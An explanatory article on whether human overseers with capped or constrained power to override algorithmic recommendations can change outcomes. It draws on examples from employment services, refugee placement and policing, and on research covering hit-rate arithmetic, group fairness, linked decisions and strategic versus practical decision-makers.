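# Can a Human Overseer with Limited Power to Override an Algorithm Meaningfully Change Decisions?

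## What does it mean to have limited power to override an algorithm?

Public agencies and companies use algorithms to help decide which unemployed people get training, where refugees settle and how much stock goes into a vending machine. In many of these systems, the algorithm proposes a decision for each case, and an employee either lets it stand or changes it. People usually call this "human oversight" or a "human in the loop". The employee often cannot change as many proposals as they would like, because the employer caps the number of changes, requires a manager's approval, or leaves no time to look at most cases properly.

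We can infer little about how much a human can do in such a system from their presence alone. According to the EDPS (2026), the European Union's data protection supervisor, how effective human oversight is depends largely on how an organisation designs and carries it out. That design includes the limit on the human's power to disagree.

### From a score to a decision

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes how Sweden's employment service used an algorithm in 2022. The agency's model used 26 facts about each job seeker and their postal area, such as age, education, past unemployment and local income, to estimate how likely the person was to find work within six months. It turned this estimate into a score between 0 and 1, and a cutoff determined the recommendation. For most of that year, the cutoff for people in their first months of unemployment was 0.2. Those above it got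 a recommendation to look for work independently, and those below it got a recommendation for a support programme. A caseworker met the job seeker, saw the recommendation but not the score, and made the decision.

A *recommendation* is the decision an algorithm proposes for one case, which takes effect unless a human changes it. An *override* is a human's decision to do something else in that case. The *overseer* is the person who reviews recommendations one by one and may override them.

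Somebody also had to choose the algorithm and decide what it was for. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) calls this person or body the *strategic decision-maker* and the overseer the *practical decision-maker*. The strategic decision-maker may be a minister, a regulator or an agency's management. In Switzerland it is the migration authority, which uses a tool called GeoMatch to propose one of the country's 26 cantons for each refugee case. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) explains that the authority selected the personal characteristics used to predict employment and set the rule for combining the prospects of several adults in one case. The tool then looks for the allocation with the highest predicted employment that the cantons have room for, and placement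 officers work with the result.

The strategic decision-maker can change the outcome of individual cases, because the cutoff applied to an estimated score is a policy choice. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the letters that Swedish job seekers receive, notes that the agency sometimes adjusts its thresholds, partly to meet volume goals tied to its budget. A person can therefore go from "suitable" to "not suitable" for a programme even though nothing in their life has changed.

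The overseer can notice things about a person that the algorithm has no data on. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish a person's recorded features, which the algorithm uses to make its prediction, from everything else about that person. A caseworker may use this unrecorded information deliberately, for example when a job seeker mentions an offer that is about to come through. The caseworker may also respond to it without noticing, as when a person's appearance sets off a prejudice. Both depend on the caseworker being able to act on unrecorded information, so it is hard to see how an organisation could prevent the unnoticed responses while still allowing the deliberate ones.

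### The forms a limit can take

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of overrides, which researchers have defined in three ways. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker in a homelessness service who has an *override budget* of at most K overrides over T periods. Tschiatschek and colleagues instead cap the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the overseer overrides, at some level ε. For a known number of cases N, the two caps are equivalent, with K = εN, but if the caseload grows, only the rate cap allows more overrides. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a Chinese vending-machine company in which one group of workers could make at most two downward changes per machine to the stock the algorithm proposed. Workers could not carry unused changes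 over to another machine.

A limit can also apply to the size of each change. This only makes sense when the decision is a quantity, because a yes-or-no decision can't be changed slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) describes forecasting experiments in which some participants could move an algorithm's forecast up or down by only a few percentage points. A stricter limit seems to have operated at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. In an entry for the Online Journalism Awards, reporters from the health news outlet STAT described an overall target of keeping patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the days an algorithm had projected. For a single 20-day stay, that would allow a change of less than five hours. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage.

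Some rules restrict the direction of an override. An *upward override* raises the risk level, service or quantity that the algorithm recommended, and a *downward override* lowers it. Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman's abuser will attack her again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a power to raise that score by hand but doesn't mention one to lower it. A one-way rule makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The vending-machine experiment capped the number of downward overrides, so its rule depended on both direction and number.

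Approval requirements can also limit overrides. Rambjer reports that in 2022 a Swedish caseworker needed a committee's consent to move someone into job search assistance (coaching, help with CVs and the like) against the algorithm's recommendation. Moving someone out required only a written reason, though the agency strongly advised against it. There was no maximum number of overrides, but moving someone in took much more effort than moving someone out.

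The last form of limited power is not set by any formal rule. Polish job centres once used a profiling system whose results clerks were free to reject, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Clerks mostly accepted the results because they lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if a decision was later questioned.

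The Polish figure shows why a cap on overrides, which is a rule, should be distinguished from an override rate, which is how often people override. A clerk who overrides 1% of recommendations may have reached a cap, be short of time, or simply agree with the other 99%. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would produce the same low rate in an office with no cap. A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show how much power an overseer has.

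### Why organisations limit the human, and why they keep one

Consistency is the reason governments give most readily. The Swedish government commissioned its tool in 2019 to make assessments of job seekers more consistent and more accurate, and Poland's labour ministry wanted local decisions to be more standardised. This reflects a concern for equal treatment. Swedish job seekers book a time slot and get whichever caseworker the system allocates to it, so if caseworkers override freely and differ in their habits, two people in the same situation can get different support because they booked different slots.

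A related worry is that overrides introduce bias. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports interviews with people affected by the child welfare system. One participant did not want to leave the whole decision to a tool, but wondered about letting a caseworker override it, asking "is that just sort of a form of bias in itself?" Overrides can also make decisions worse without any prejudice. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that managers' overrides at an automobile spare-parts retailer significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions.

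Scarce resources can limit an overseer's power to override even where nobody distrusts the overseer. If a housing programme has 40 free places, a caseworker cannot use overrides to place 60 households. Pokharel and colleagues list such downstream resources, along with managers' oversight and workload, among the limits on the capacity to override.

The most common reason given for having an overseer is that a person may have information the algorithm lacks. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) recounts a study of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, whose algorithm chose a box size for each order but ignored the fact that some goods fold or compress. Warehouse workers, who handled the goods, could pack some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended. More generally, an overseer can make exceptions based on facts that a rule leaves out. The theory of street-level bureaucracy,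 which studies the discretion of front-line officials, holds that no central rule can encode everything a caseworker knows about a local situation.

Another reason to keep a human involved is that organisations and regulators want a person who can answer for a decision about someone's life. According to Rambjer, regulation in the European Union and the United States requires humans to keep the final say in most public uses of such algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues argued that people may also be more willing to use an algorithm if they can occasionally alter its judgments. These changes often make forecasts worse, but the gain from having people use the algorithm at all may outweigh the damage, especially if a limit keeps the changes small. This argument supports limited power in particular, and it doesn't depend on the human being right.

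### Three things "changing decisions" can mean

Whether an overseer can change decisions depends a good deal on what one counts as a change.

In the narrowest sense, an overseer changes decisions by altering individual cases, for example by giving a training place to someone the algorithm would have turned away. The effect on that person may be large, however many other recommendations the overseer leaves unchanged.

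A second sense concerns totals, such as the share of decisions that turn out to be correct or the rate at which different groups receive a benefit. *Demographic parity*, for example, is the condition that different groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, as when the same share of women and men get training. Individual decisions can change without changing a total. If a caseworker takes a training place from one woman and gives it to another, the outcome changes for both women, but the rate for women stays the same.

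The third sense is less familiar, and it is the one that most interests Tschiatschek and colleagues. They treat the values a system serves as statistics of society, for instance the change in unemployment among women. (This is a narrow use of the word. A caseworker who treats people with more respect changes no value in this sense.) The strategic decision-maker picks the algorithm A that scores highest on

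F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A),

where g is the main objective, such as correct predictions, each ρ is one of the social statistics, and each weight w expresses how much that statistic matters relative to the rest. An overseer never touches the weights. But once the overrides are in, the decisions that people actually receive may match those of an algorithm with different weights, one that the strategic decision-maker considered and rejected, or never thought of. The overseer has then changed which values the system serves, possibly without meaning to.

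This makes it harder to say which overrides are correct. The *hit rate*, the share of overrides that replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision, depends on a standard of what is right. Suppose that one job seeker has a 20% chance of finding work without training and 25% with it, while another has 50% without and 70% with. An algorithm that ranks people by need would select the first for training. A caseworker who wants as many people as possible in work would select the second, whose chances rise more. Neither choice rests on a wrong prediction. Rambjer argues of the Swedish tool that even a perfect forecast of who will stay unemployed would identify the people a programme helps most only if the benefit falls steadily as people's chances without it rise, which is unlikely to hold for everyone. Pokharel and colleagues build their model on the same gap between need and benefit. Its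 default rule favours the most vulnerable household, and its overseer departs from the rule when another household would gain more.

### The running example: 1,000 job seekers

An invented employment office, loosely based on the motivating example of Tschiatschek and colleagues, illustrates these ideas. A thousand people register as unemployed. An algorithm uses each person's age, gender, care duties and work history to predict their chance of finding a job within three months, and recommends training for 300 of them but not for the other 700. The office's management is the strategic decision-maker. It chose this algorithm to reduce unemployment, and it also wants women and men to get training at similar rates.

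One caseworker reviews all 1,000 recommendations and may override at most 50, so K = 50 and ε = 5%. An upward override gives training to one of the 700, and a downward override withholds it from one of the 300. If 30 of the 50 overrides correct a wrong recommendation, the hit rate is 60%.

The single caseworker is a simplification. A real agency divides oversight among many people, each of whom sees only the job seekers in one area and may know little about what colleagues elsewhere are doing. The example also deliberately leaves open how many of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and whether the caseworker can tell which ones. It doesn't specify whether the 300 training places are a hard limit, in which case every upward override requires a downward one. Nor does it specify whether the files arrive all at once or one at a time over a year. If they arrive one at a time, the caseworker has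 to decide in March whether a case deserves one of the 50 overrides without knowing who will come in November.

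## How much can a small number of overrides change?

The employment office has 1,000 job seekers and one caseworker, who may override 50 of the algorithm's recommendations. If the algorithm is right about 80% of the job seekers, by the office's own standard, then 800 recommendations are right and 200 are wrong.

### The limit on accuracy

Each decision has only two possible answers, training or no training. Overriding a wrong recommendation therefore always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a mistake. If the hit rate is h, the 50 overrides consist of 50h corrections and 50(1 − h) new mistakes, so the number of right decisions changes by

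50h − 50(1 − h) = 50(2h − 1).

| Hit rate | Corrections | New mistakes | Right decisions afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 850 | 85% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 810 | 81% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 800 | 80% |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 770 | 77% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 750 | 75% |

Overrides change accuracy by ε(2h − 1), where ε is the share of decisions overridden and h is the share of those overrides that are correct. A 5% cap on overrides therefore limits the change to 5 percentage points in either direction, however skilled or prejudiced the caseworker is. If a caseworker overrides 5% of 1,000 decisions and half of those overrides are correct, accuracy stays the same, although 50 people get a different decision.

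A caseworker who picked files at random would have a hit rate of about 20%, because one recommendation in five is wrong. Random overrides reduce accuracy more when the algorithm is better. If the algorithm were right 95% of the time, only 1 in 20 random overrides would correct a mistake, and 50 of them would lower accuracy by 4.5 points instead of 3.

Removing the cap has a limited benefit. A caseworker with a 60% hit rate gains 1 percentage point of accuracy from 50 overrides. Without a cap, the same caseworker would correct all the algorithm's mistakes after about 333 overrides but make 133 new ones, so accuracy would peak at just under 87%. The real peak would probably be lower, because a sensible caseworker corrects the clearest mistakes first and the hit rate then falls.

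The arithmetic changes slightly when there are more than two options. A Swiss placement officer who overrides a recommended canton can replace one bad choice with another, which uses up an override without changing accuracy. The 5-point ceiling still holds, but the break-even point is no longer 50%. Accuracy rises whenever corrections outnumber new mistakes.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

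Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and an employment office may not. It can miss someone who should have had training, at a cost c_M, or waste a place on someone who didn't need it, at a cost c_W. An upward override saves c_M if it is right and adds c_W if it is wrong. It therefore pays on average if

h > c_W / (c_W + c_M).

For a downward override the two costs trade places, and the break-even hit rate is c_M / (c_W + c_M).

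If missing a person is four times as bad as wasting a place, an upward override, which gives someone training, does more good than harm on average if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. A downward override, which takes training away, needs more than an 80% chance. Suppose the 200 mistakes consist of 100 missed people among the 700 and 100 wasted places among the 300. Overrides made at random would then be right 14% of the time upward and 33% of the time downward. A caseworker only slightly better than chance at spotting missed people would therefore do some good by adding them, but would have to be far better than chance at spotting wasted places to justify taking training away.

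The same overall hit rate can produce a gain or a loss, depending on the direction of the overrides. If 30 of 50 overrides are hits, and a missed case is as bad as four wasted places, then 50 upward overrides do as much good as avoiding 100 wasted places (30 × 4 − 20). With the same hit rate, 50 downward overrides do as much harm as wasting 50 places (30 − 20 × 4). This difference is the reasoning behind one-way rules, such as the one that lets Spanish police raise a risk score by hand.

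A hard limit on training places returns the break-even hit rate to 50%, no matter how much worse one mistake is than the other. If the office has exactly 300 places, every upward override needs a downward one, so 50 overrides make 25 swaps. A swap that is right on both sides reduces total costs by c_M + c_W, one that is wrong on both sides raises them by the same amount, and one that is right on only one side leaves them unchanged.

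### Why group outcomes move further

Overrides can change a small group's results a great deal while barely changing accuracy. Suppose the office recommends 380 people for training instead of 300. They include 20 of 100 recent immigrants and 360 of the 900 other people. The recommendation rates are 20% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

If the caseworker makes twenty upward overrides in the small group, its rate rises to 40% and the gap closes, while twenty downward overrides cut its rate to zero and double the gap. Either way, the caseworker changes the decision in only 2% of all files, so accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points, and not at all if half of the overrides are right. A manager who monitored only accuracy could easily fail to notice that immigrants had stopped getting training.

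The general rule follows from the size of the group. Let a group make up a share g of N people. A cap of ε allows εN overrides, and if all of them go to the group's gN members in the same direction, the group's rate moves by

εN / gN = ε/g.

Using all 50 overrides could move the small group's rate by up to 50 percentage points (0.05 / 0.10), unless it reaches 0% or 100% first. The same number could move the rate for women, who are half of all job seekers, by at most 10 points. The large effect of a few overrides on a small group's rate helps to explain why very different weightings of social values can lead to nearly the same decisions. Tschiatschek and colleagues found this when they compared weightings whose decisions differed in no more than 1% of cases.

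If the number of training places is fixed, closing the gap takes 36 overrides instead of 20. Eighteen swaps, each requiring two overrides, would give training to 38 of the 100 and 342 of the 900, which is exactly 38% of each group.

The effect also depends on whether the cap covers the whole office or each caseworker separately. Suppose ten caseworkers have 100 files and five overrides each. If the small group's 100 members are spread evenly, each caseworker sees ten of them and can change the decision for five, so the group's rate can still move by 50 percentage points. If all 100 live in one caseworker's district, that caseworker can change only five of their decisions, and the group's rate can move by just 5 points. A separate cap for each caseworker therefore limits both how much a prejudiced caseworker can harm a concentrated group and how much a good one can correct an algorithm that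 treats the group badly.

*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) studies the same trade-off for algorithms that correct other algorithms. It aims to make an existing model fairer while changing as few of its predictions as possible, so that a company doesn't have to validate the model all over again. It measures demographic parity as the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. It proves that a given number of changes raises this ratio the most if all of them go to one group, up to the point where the rates are equal. In the office, the ratio starts at 0.50. Ten upward overrides in the small group raise it to 0.75, ten downward overrides among the others raise it only to 0.51, and five of each raise it to 0.63.

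The proof leaves out accuracy, which Di Gennaro and colleagues examined in experiments. On Compas, a dataset of American criminal defendants, their method changed 8% of a model's predictions. The ratio between racial groups rose from 0.60 to 0.78, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. It follows that roughly a quarter of the changes corrected a mistake, fewer than random changes would have. This is to be expected, since the method chose the changes partly for their effect on parity. The method had also learned from thousands of cases at once, so a caseworker who sees one file at a time would probably achieve less parity with the same number of changes.

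Overrides can also make outcomes unfair when the recommendations are fair, for instance if a caseworker follows them for men and ignores them for women. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) defines recommendations as "compliance-robustly fair" if no pattern of following and ignoring them can make decisions less fair than the human's own would have been. No recommendations can guarantee more, because a human who ignores all of them makes the same decisions as they would have alone. This definition allows any number of overrides. If overrides are capped, ε/g limits the damage to a group even when the recommendations are not compliance-robustly fair.

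### When one decision affects the next

These limits all assume that cases are separate. Suppose instead that the algorithm recommends a language course in spring to prepare a job seeker for nursing training in autumn. The caseworker accepts the language course but then overrides the nursing training. The job seeker has spent months preparing for training they won't receive, and might have been better off if the caseworker had rejected both.

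*Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) gives an example in which a person makes two decisions in a row. Their usual choices earn 2 points in total. An algorithm recommends changing both, which would earn 3. The first change lowers the total by half a point unless the second is also made, so a person who accepts the first and rejects the second earns 1.5.

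When decisions are linked, a smaller override budget can make a mistaken overseer more harmful. An overseer who distrusts the plan and has two overrides left can reject both changes and keep the 2 points. With only one override left, the overseer can reject only one change and ends up with 1.5.

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, the operations researchers Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a general model of such situations using a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of sequential decisions. At each step, the system is in some state, such as a patient's condition. A person takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to another state with a probability that depends on the action. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor λ between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximize the total reward.

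A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The person has a habitual policy, π_base, and the algorithm recommends another, π_alg. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise acts from habit. The policy that actually operates is a mixture:

π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base.

The override rate can't exceed 1 − θ on average, and it is lower wherever habit and recommendation agree. The model has no override budget. The person in it also has no special knowledge of the case, so the model is better suited to studying the harm that overrides do than the good.

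Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate what can go wrong with a five-state example, which they suggest reading as a medical decision. A doctor chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one, then chooses a follow-up. The patient ends up in either a good state, worth 1 point per step forever, or a bad state, worth nothing. The new treatment also adds a one-time bonus of 0.1 points.

The doctor habitually gives the familiar treatment and then the correct follow-up for it. The algorithm recommends the new treatment and then the correct follow-up for that. Either policy, on its own, always leads to the good state. But the doctor's habitual follow-up is wrong for the new treatment, and the algorithm's recommended follow-up is wrong for the familiar one, which matters only when someone mixes the two policies.

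A patient therefore reaches the bad state whenever the doctor follows the algorithm at exactly one of the two steps. The probability of that is 2θ(1 − θ), or 9.5% if the doctor follows 95% of recommendations. Seen from the start, the good state is worth λ²/(1 − λ), so the expected loss is

2θ(1 − θ) × λ²/(1 − λ).

However rare the deviations are, this loss grows without limit as λ approaches 1 and the distant future counts almost as much as the present, while the bonus never adds more than 0.1. With λ = 0.99, the algorithm would improve on habit only if the doctor followed more than about 99.95% of recommendations.

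This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the total loss grows only as the amount at stake grows. At 95% adherence, the loss stays below 9.5% of what the doctor would have achieved by habit. That share can become much larger if more steps depend on one another. For example, if a plan fails unless the person follows all 20 steps, a 5% chance of deviating at each step ruins about 64% of plans.

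Mixing two policies can also help patients. If the state that neither policy reaches on its own is worth 2 points per step, the same deviations leave patients better off on average than either policy would, as long as adherence is neither too low nor perfect. This can happen only if the algorithm's policy wasn't the best possible one.

### Adjusting the recommendations

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's remedy is to choose recommendations knowing that people will follow only some of them. The designer picks the π_alg that makes the mixture π_eff perform best, rather than the one that would perform best if everybody obeyed. This is no harder to compute than the ordinary problem, because the designer only replaces the consequences of each action with a weighted average of that action's consequences, with weight θ, and those of the person's habit, with weight 1 − θ.

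In the medical example, the adjusted algorithm recommends the familiar treatment unless adherence is high enough. The threshold is 90% for λ = 0.5 and about 99.9% for λ = 0.99. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that these recommendations never do worse than habit alone, and that higher adherence never makes the result worse. The designer must know the person's habits and have an estimate of θ. If θ could lie anywhere in a range, planning for the lowest value gives the best worst-case result.

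The benefit of accounting for partial adherence depends heavily on what people do when they deviate from the algorithm's recommendations. In a simulated machine-repair problem, ignoring partial adherence reduced the achievable reward by up to 13.34% when the operator's habit was never to repair anything, and by up to 4.01% when the habit was more sensible. In a simplified medical problem, the largest loss was 6.52% if the doctor always fell back on a low dose, 0.97% for a medium dose and close to zero for a high dose.

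These losses all occurred at fairly low adherence. Even with the worst habits, the ordinary recommendations were the best available once people followed at least 88% of them in the repair problem and 82% in the medical one. Overrides as rare as 5% and spread evenly could still do harm, but an organisation in a similar position would gain nothing by adjusting its recommendations. The five-state example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

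Recommendations need no adjustment when decisions don't affect later cases. If patients arrive independently of one another, for example, the best recommendation for each is the same however likely the doctor is to follow it. The same is true for the employment office, as long as its decision on one file doesn't affect the others.

People may also follow a recommendation only partly. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers driver assistance, home heating and irrigation, where this is easy to do. It replaces the single number θ with P(a | r, x), the probability that a person takes action a after recommendation r in circumstances x. For example, a designer who knows that drivers accelerate more than the system advises could lower the recommended acceleration so that drivers reach the intended one.

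Hüyük and Doshi-Velez keep the recommendations the same but change how the system presents them. They measure the link between two decisions by how much less likely the algorithm would be to choose the first if the second were unavailable, and the system offers strongly linked decisions as a package. In 100 simulated environments, letting users pick single recommendations tended to leave them worse off than before in the worst case. Packages avoided this and still helped users who were willing to make only a few changes. An organisation with an override budget could apply this idea by counting the rejection of a whole package as one override, so that overseers don't run out of overrides partway through rejecting it.

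### Overrides that fall at random

A few overrides change the most when they disrupt a plan whose parts depend on each other or are concentrated in one small group, and much less when they are spread at random across many separate cases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates this for online shopping. An AI agent chooses among six products on behalf of consumers, with biases such as favouring products near the top of the list. The platform that ranks the products and the sellers who describe them learn by trial and error what earns them the most, and so learn to exploit those biases.

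Affonso measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Surplus averaged 0.303 in a fair market, where the platform ranks products by quality and sellers don't manipulate their descriptions. It fell 37.1%, to 0.191, when the platform and sellers had both learned to exploit the agent.

Affonso then let consumers override the agent at random and buy the highest-quality product instead. Overriding 10% of recommendations reduced the harm by only 9%, and overriding 20% reduced it by 20%. Even when consumers overrode half of all recommendations, 41% of the harm remained. The simulation assumes that consumers who override always pick the best product, which favors the human because an override can never make a purchase worse. But random overrides are no more likely to replace bad recommendations than good ones, so overriding a tenth of recommendations removes only about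 a tenth of the harm.

The percentages may understate how much consumers regain. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, which leaves a surplus of 0.41. If half of all purchases brought a surplus of 0.41 and the rest still brought 0.191, the average would be about 0.30, almost the level of the fair market. Yet Affonso reports a remaining harm of 15.1%. The most likely explanation is that the comparison is with a fair market in which consumers override just as often and so are also better off.

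Changing the agent worked far better than overriding it. When Affonso removed the agent's biases, almost all the harm disappeared without any overrides. An overseer who can't change the algorithm has to compensate by choosing well which cases to override.

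## Can a few overrides defeat the goals the algorithm was chosen for?

An overseer works with an algorithm that somebody else chose. In a poster at a machine-learning workshop in July 2024, Tschiatschek and colleagues, three computer scientists and two philosophers at the University of Vienna, claim that overseers who make "only few corrections" can still have a significant effect on the values a system serves. They claim that including a human therefore doesn't guarantee correct or ethical decisions. Economists call this kind of difficulty the principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but may have different priorities or know different things.

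### The model

The model describes one decision about one person. The person's *state* is everything about them at that moment, including both recorded features and facts the algorithm has no data on. The law may keep some facts, such as race or gender, out of the algorithm's data.

The algorithm makes a prediction from the features and recommends a treatment, such as training. The overseer then decides which treatment the person gets. That treatment and the person's current state produce the outcome, which is the person's state at the next point in time. Outside events, such as a new law on care duties, can also affect the outcome but are not included in the model.

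The strategic decision-maker acts only once, by choosing the algorithm that scores highest on F, which is the main objective plus the weighted social statistics. Few organisations have written such a formula. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest interviewing the people in charge about aims such as "equal chances for different groups", then drafting an objective from their answers and refining it with them.

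F is supposed to measure what happens to people, which depends on the treatments they get. A strategic decision-maker who compares algorithms before anyone has used them can only measure the treatments the algorithms recommend. Overrides make the treatments people get differ from the ones recommended.

### How much control the strategic decision-maker loses

According to Observation 1, a strategic decision-maker has no control over the realised values if overseers are unconstrained, because an overseer who may override everything can replace the recommendations with any decisions. This rules out only guaranteed control, since an algorithm can still influence decisions if overseers rarely override it. Polish job-centre clerks were free to reject every result of a profiling system but rarely did, so the system had a great deal of influence in practice.

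Even if overseers may override at most a share ε of recommendations, a strategic decision-maker who ignores the overrides can pick the wrong algorithm by their own standard (Observation 2). The proof gives an example in which accuracy is the only goal.

Suppose the employment office can buy one of two algorithms. The first makes the correct recommendation for 800 of the 1,000 job seekers and the second for 790, so management buys the first. The caseworker can override 50 recommendations but can't tell which are wrong, so she overrides none and the office makes 800 correct decisions. With the second algorithm, the same caseworker would have recognised and corrected 50 of the 210 mistakes, and the office would have made 840 correct decisions.

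For this to happen, the 79% algorithm has to be better than the 80% algorithm at something the caseworker can't do. If it only lacked some of the 80% algorithm's information, the caseworker could do little more than supply what was missing. For example, the 79% algorithm might use a detailed work history but ignore care duties, while the 80% algorithm uses care duties but only a rough work history. Caseworkers hear about care duties in the interview, but they would struggle to predict what will happen next from twenty years of job changes.

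The arithmetic of capped overrides shows how far this problem can go. If the caseworker uses the whole budget with either algorithm, and the hit rate is h₈₀ with the 80% algorithm and h₇₉ with the other, the 79% algorithm ends up ahead when

2ε(h₇₉ − h₈₀) > 0.01.

With ε = 5%, its hit rate must be more than 10 percentage points higher. Two hit rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so overrides can never reverse an accuracy lead of more than 2ε, which is 10 points here. If a strategic decision-maker's preferred algorithm leads by more than that, they can ignore the overseer, at least as far as accuracy is concerned.

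In the proof, the office misses a four-point gain because management didn't consider what the caseworker could contribute, but the overseer doesn't defeat anyone's goals. It is just as easy to construct an example in which the overseer does harm. A caseworker who distrusts the 80% algorithm might override 50 of its correct recommendations and lower accuracy to 75%, but would have left the 79% algorithm alone.

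Later theoretical work also examines which algorithm works best with a particular human. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) models a person who makes the final choice with some random error, such as a driver choosing among the routes that Google Maps suggests. It examines when that person does better with an algorithm whose preferences differ from their own.

### Planning for the worst overseer

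Management rarely knows in advance how its overseers will behave. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that it could choose the algorithm by a worst-case rule:

A* = arg max_A min_{π ∈ Π(A)} F(π).

Here π is a policy, meaning a full set of final decisions, and Π(A) contains every policy that overseers could produce with algorithm A. Management works out the worst result overseers could cause with each algorithm, then picks the algorithm whose worst result is the least bad.

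In the example above, this rule picks the wrong algorithm. The worst caseworker would use all 50 overrides on correct recommendations, lowering one algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 75% and the other's from 79% to 74%. When accuracy is the only goal and both algorithms have the same cap, the rule subtracts ε from each one's accuracy, so it ranks them as if there were no overseer. This is the mistake described in Observation 2.

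The rule is more useful if management can exclude some kinds of behaviour. Suppose a pilot study showed that the caseworker's hit rate never falls below 60% with the 79% algorithm, but can fall to 30% with the 80% algorithm. The worst result is then 800 right decisions with the 79% algorithm and 780 with the 80% algorithm, so the rule selects the 79% algorithm.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) applies the same worst-case reasoning to hiring. Its results depend heavily on how strongly the designer assumes people follow advice in cases they would otherwise get wrong. If the designer assumes almost no such tendency, the method still recommends hiring one type of applicant, for whom any deviation could only be a mistake. Stronger assumptions lead first to an algorithm called Predictive, which improved decisions only somewhat, and then to Complementary,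 which did best in an experiment. Baseline data alone could not have shown which of the two would do better, so an employment office in the same position would have to try both with its own caseworkers.

### When several overseers share one goal

Overseers can also miss the strategic decision-maker's goal while trying to serve it. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine an overseer who could predict perfectly how training would affect each person's chance of work. If management wanted only to get as many people as possible into jobs, the overseer could apply a simple threshold. But management might also want to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications, and an overseer who didn't know about that aim would be unlikely to serve it.

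Telling every overseer the goal may not be enough if they share the work. Suppose management wants women and men to get training at the same rate, and two caseworkers each look after a district with 500 job seekers.

| District | Women | Men | Training rate for both | Women trained | Men trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| South | 100 | 400 | 40% | 40 | 160 |
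| Both | 500 | 500 | – | 120 (24%) | 180 (36%) |

Each caseworker has achieved demographic parity in their own district, yet men are much more likely than women to get training overall.

Closing the gap would take 60 overrides, for example by giving training to 30 more women and 30 fewer men. At least one caseworker would then have to treat women and men unequally within their own district. To close the gap while treating women and men equally within each district, the office would have to move 50 places from South to North, which would take 100 overrides. A shared budget of 50 overrides is too small for either option.

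Tschiatschek and colleagues state the general argument for K overseers. Overseer k sees people drawn from a distribution p_k, and the whole population is a mixture of these distributions. A statistic such as demographic parity depends on the mixture, so K good local solutions may not add up to a good overall one. For some goals, good local solutions are enough. If management only wants as many correct decisions as possible, and neither training places nor overrides come from a shared pool, each caseworker can maximise the number in their own district without knowing anything about the other.

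One proposed remedy is to show overseers running statistics on everybody's decisions, with suggestions for how to use them. This would reveal the 12-point gap, but not who should act on it. If both caseworkers saw that 30 more women needed places and each added 30, they would add 30 too many. Management would also have to decide whether the gap is a problem. It might have good reasons to fund more training in South, and it might care more about equal treatment within each district than across the region.

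### The housing experiments

Tschiatschek and colleagues ran three computer experiments to measure how much overseers can change. They found few public employment datasets with information about individuals, so they used a well-known Boston-area housing dataset. Its 506 records describe census tracts, which are small statistical areas, rather than people or single houses (Guo, 2025, *Boston Housing and fairness assessment*). The task was to predict from 13 features whether the typical home in a tract was worth more than the median.

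The algorithm was a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The training procedure rewarded good predictions but subtracted two penalties, one for a feature labelled "proportion of blacks by town" and one for the property-tax rate. For each of these sensitive features, the penalty was

ρ = |(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄) dᵢ|,

where n is the number of records, xᵢ is the feature's value for tract i, x̄ is its average and dᵢ is the model's prediction. If the predictions are simply yes or no, ρ is zero when the tracts predicted to be expensive have the same average value as all tracts. In the employment office, a similar penalty for age would be zero if the people recommended for training were, on average, as old as everybody else.

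The intended weights were 0.5 for the race feature and 0.25 for the tax rate. In the first experiment, Tschiatschek and colleagues represented the overseer as a second model with different weights, and searched for weights that led to nearly the same decisions as the intended ones. A wide range of weights changed at most 1% of decisions, or about five tracts. They concluded that an overseer who is allowed to change 1% of decisions can "blur" the strategic decision-maker's values, and that some power has passed to the overseer.

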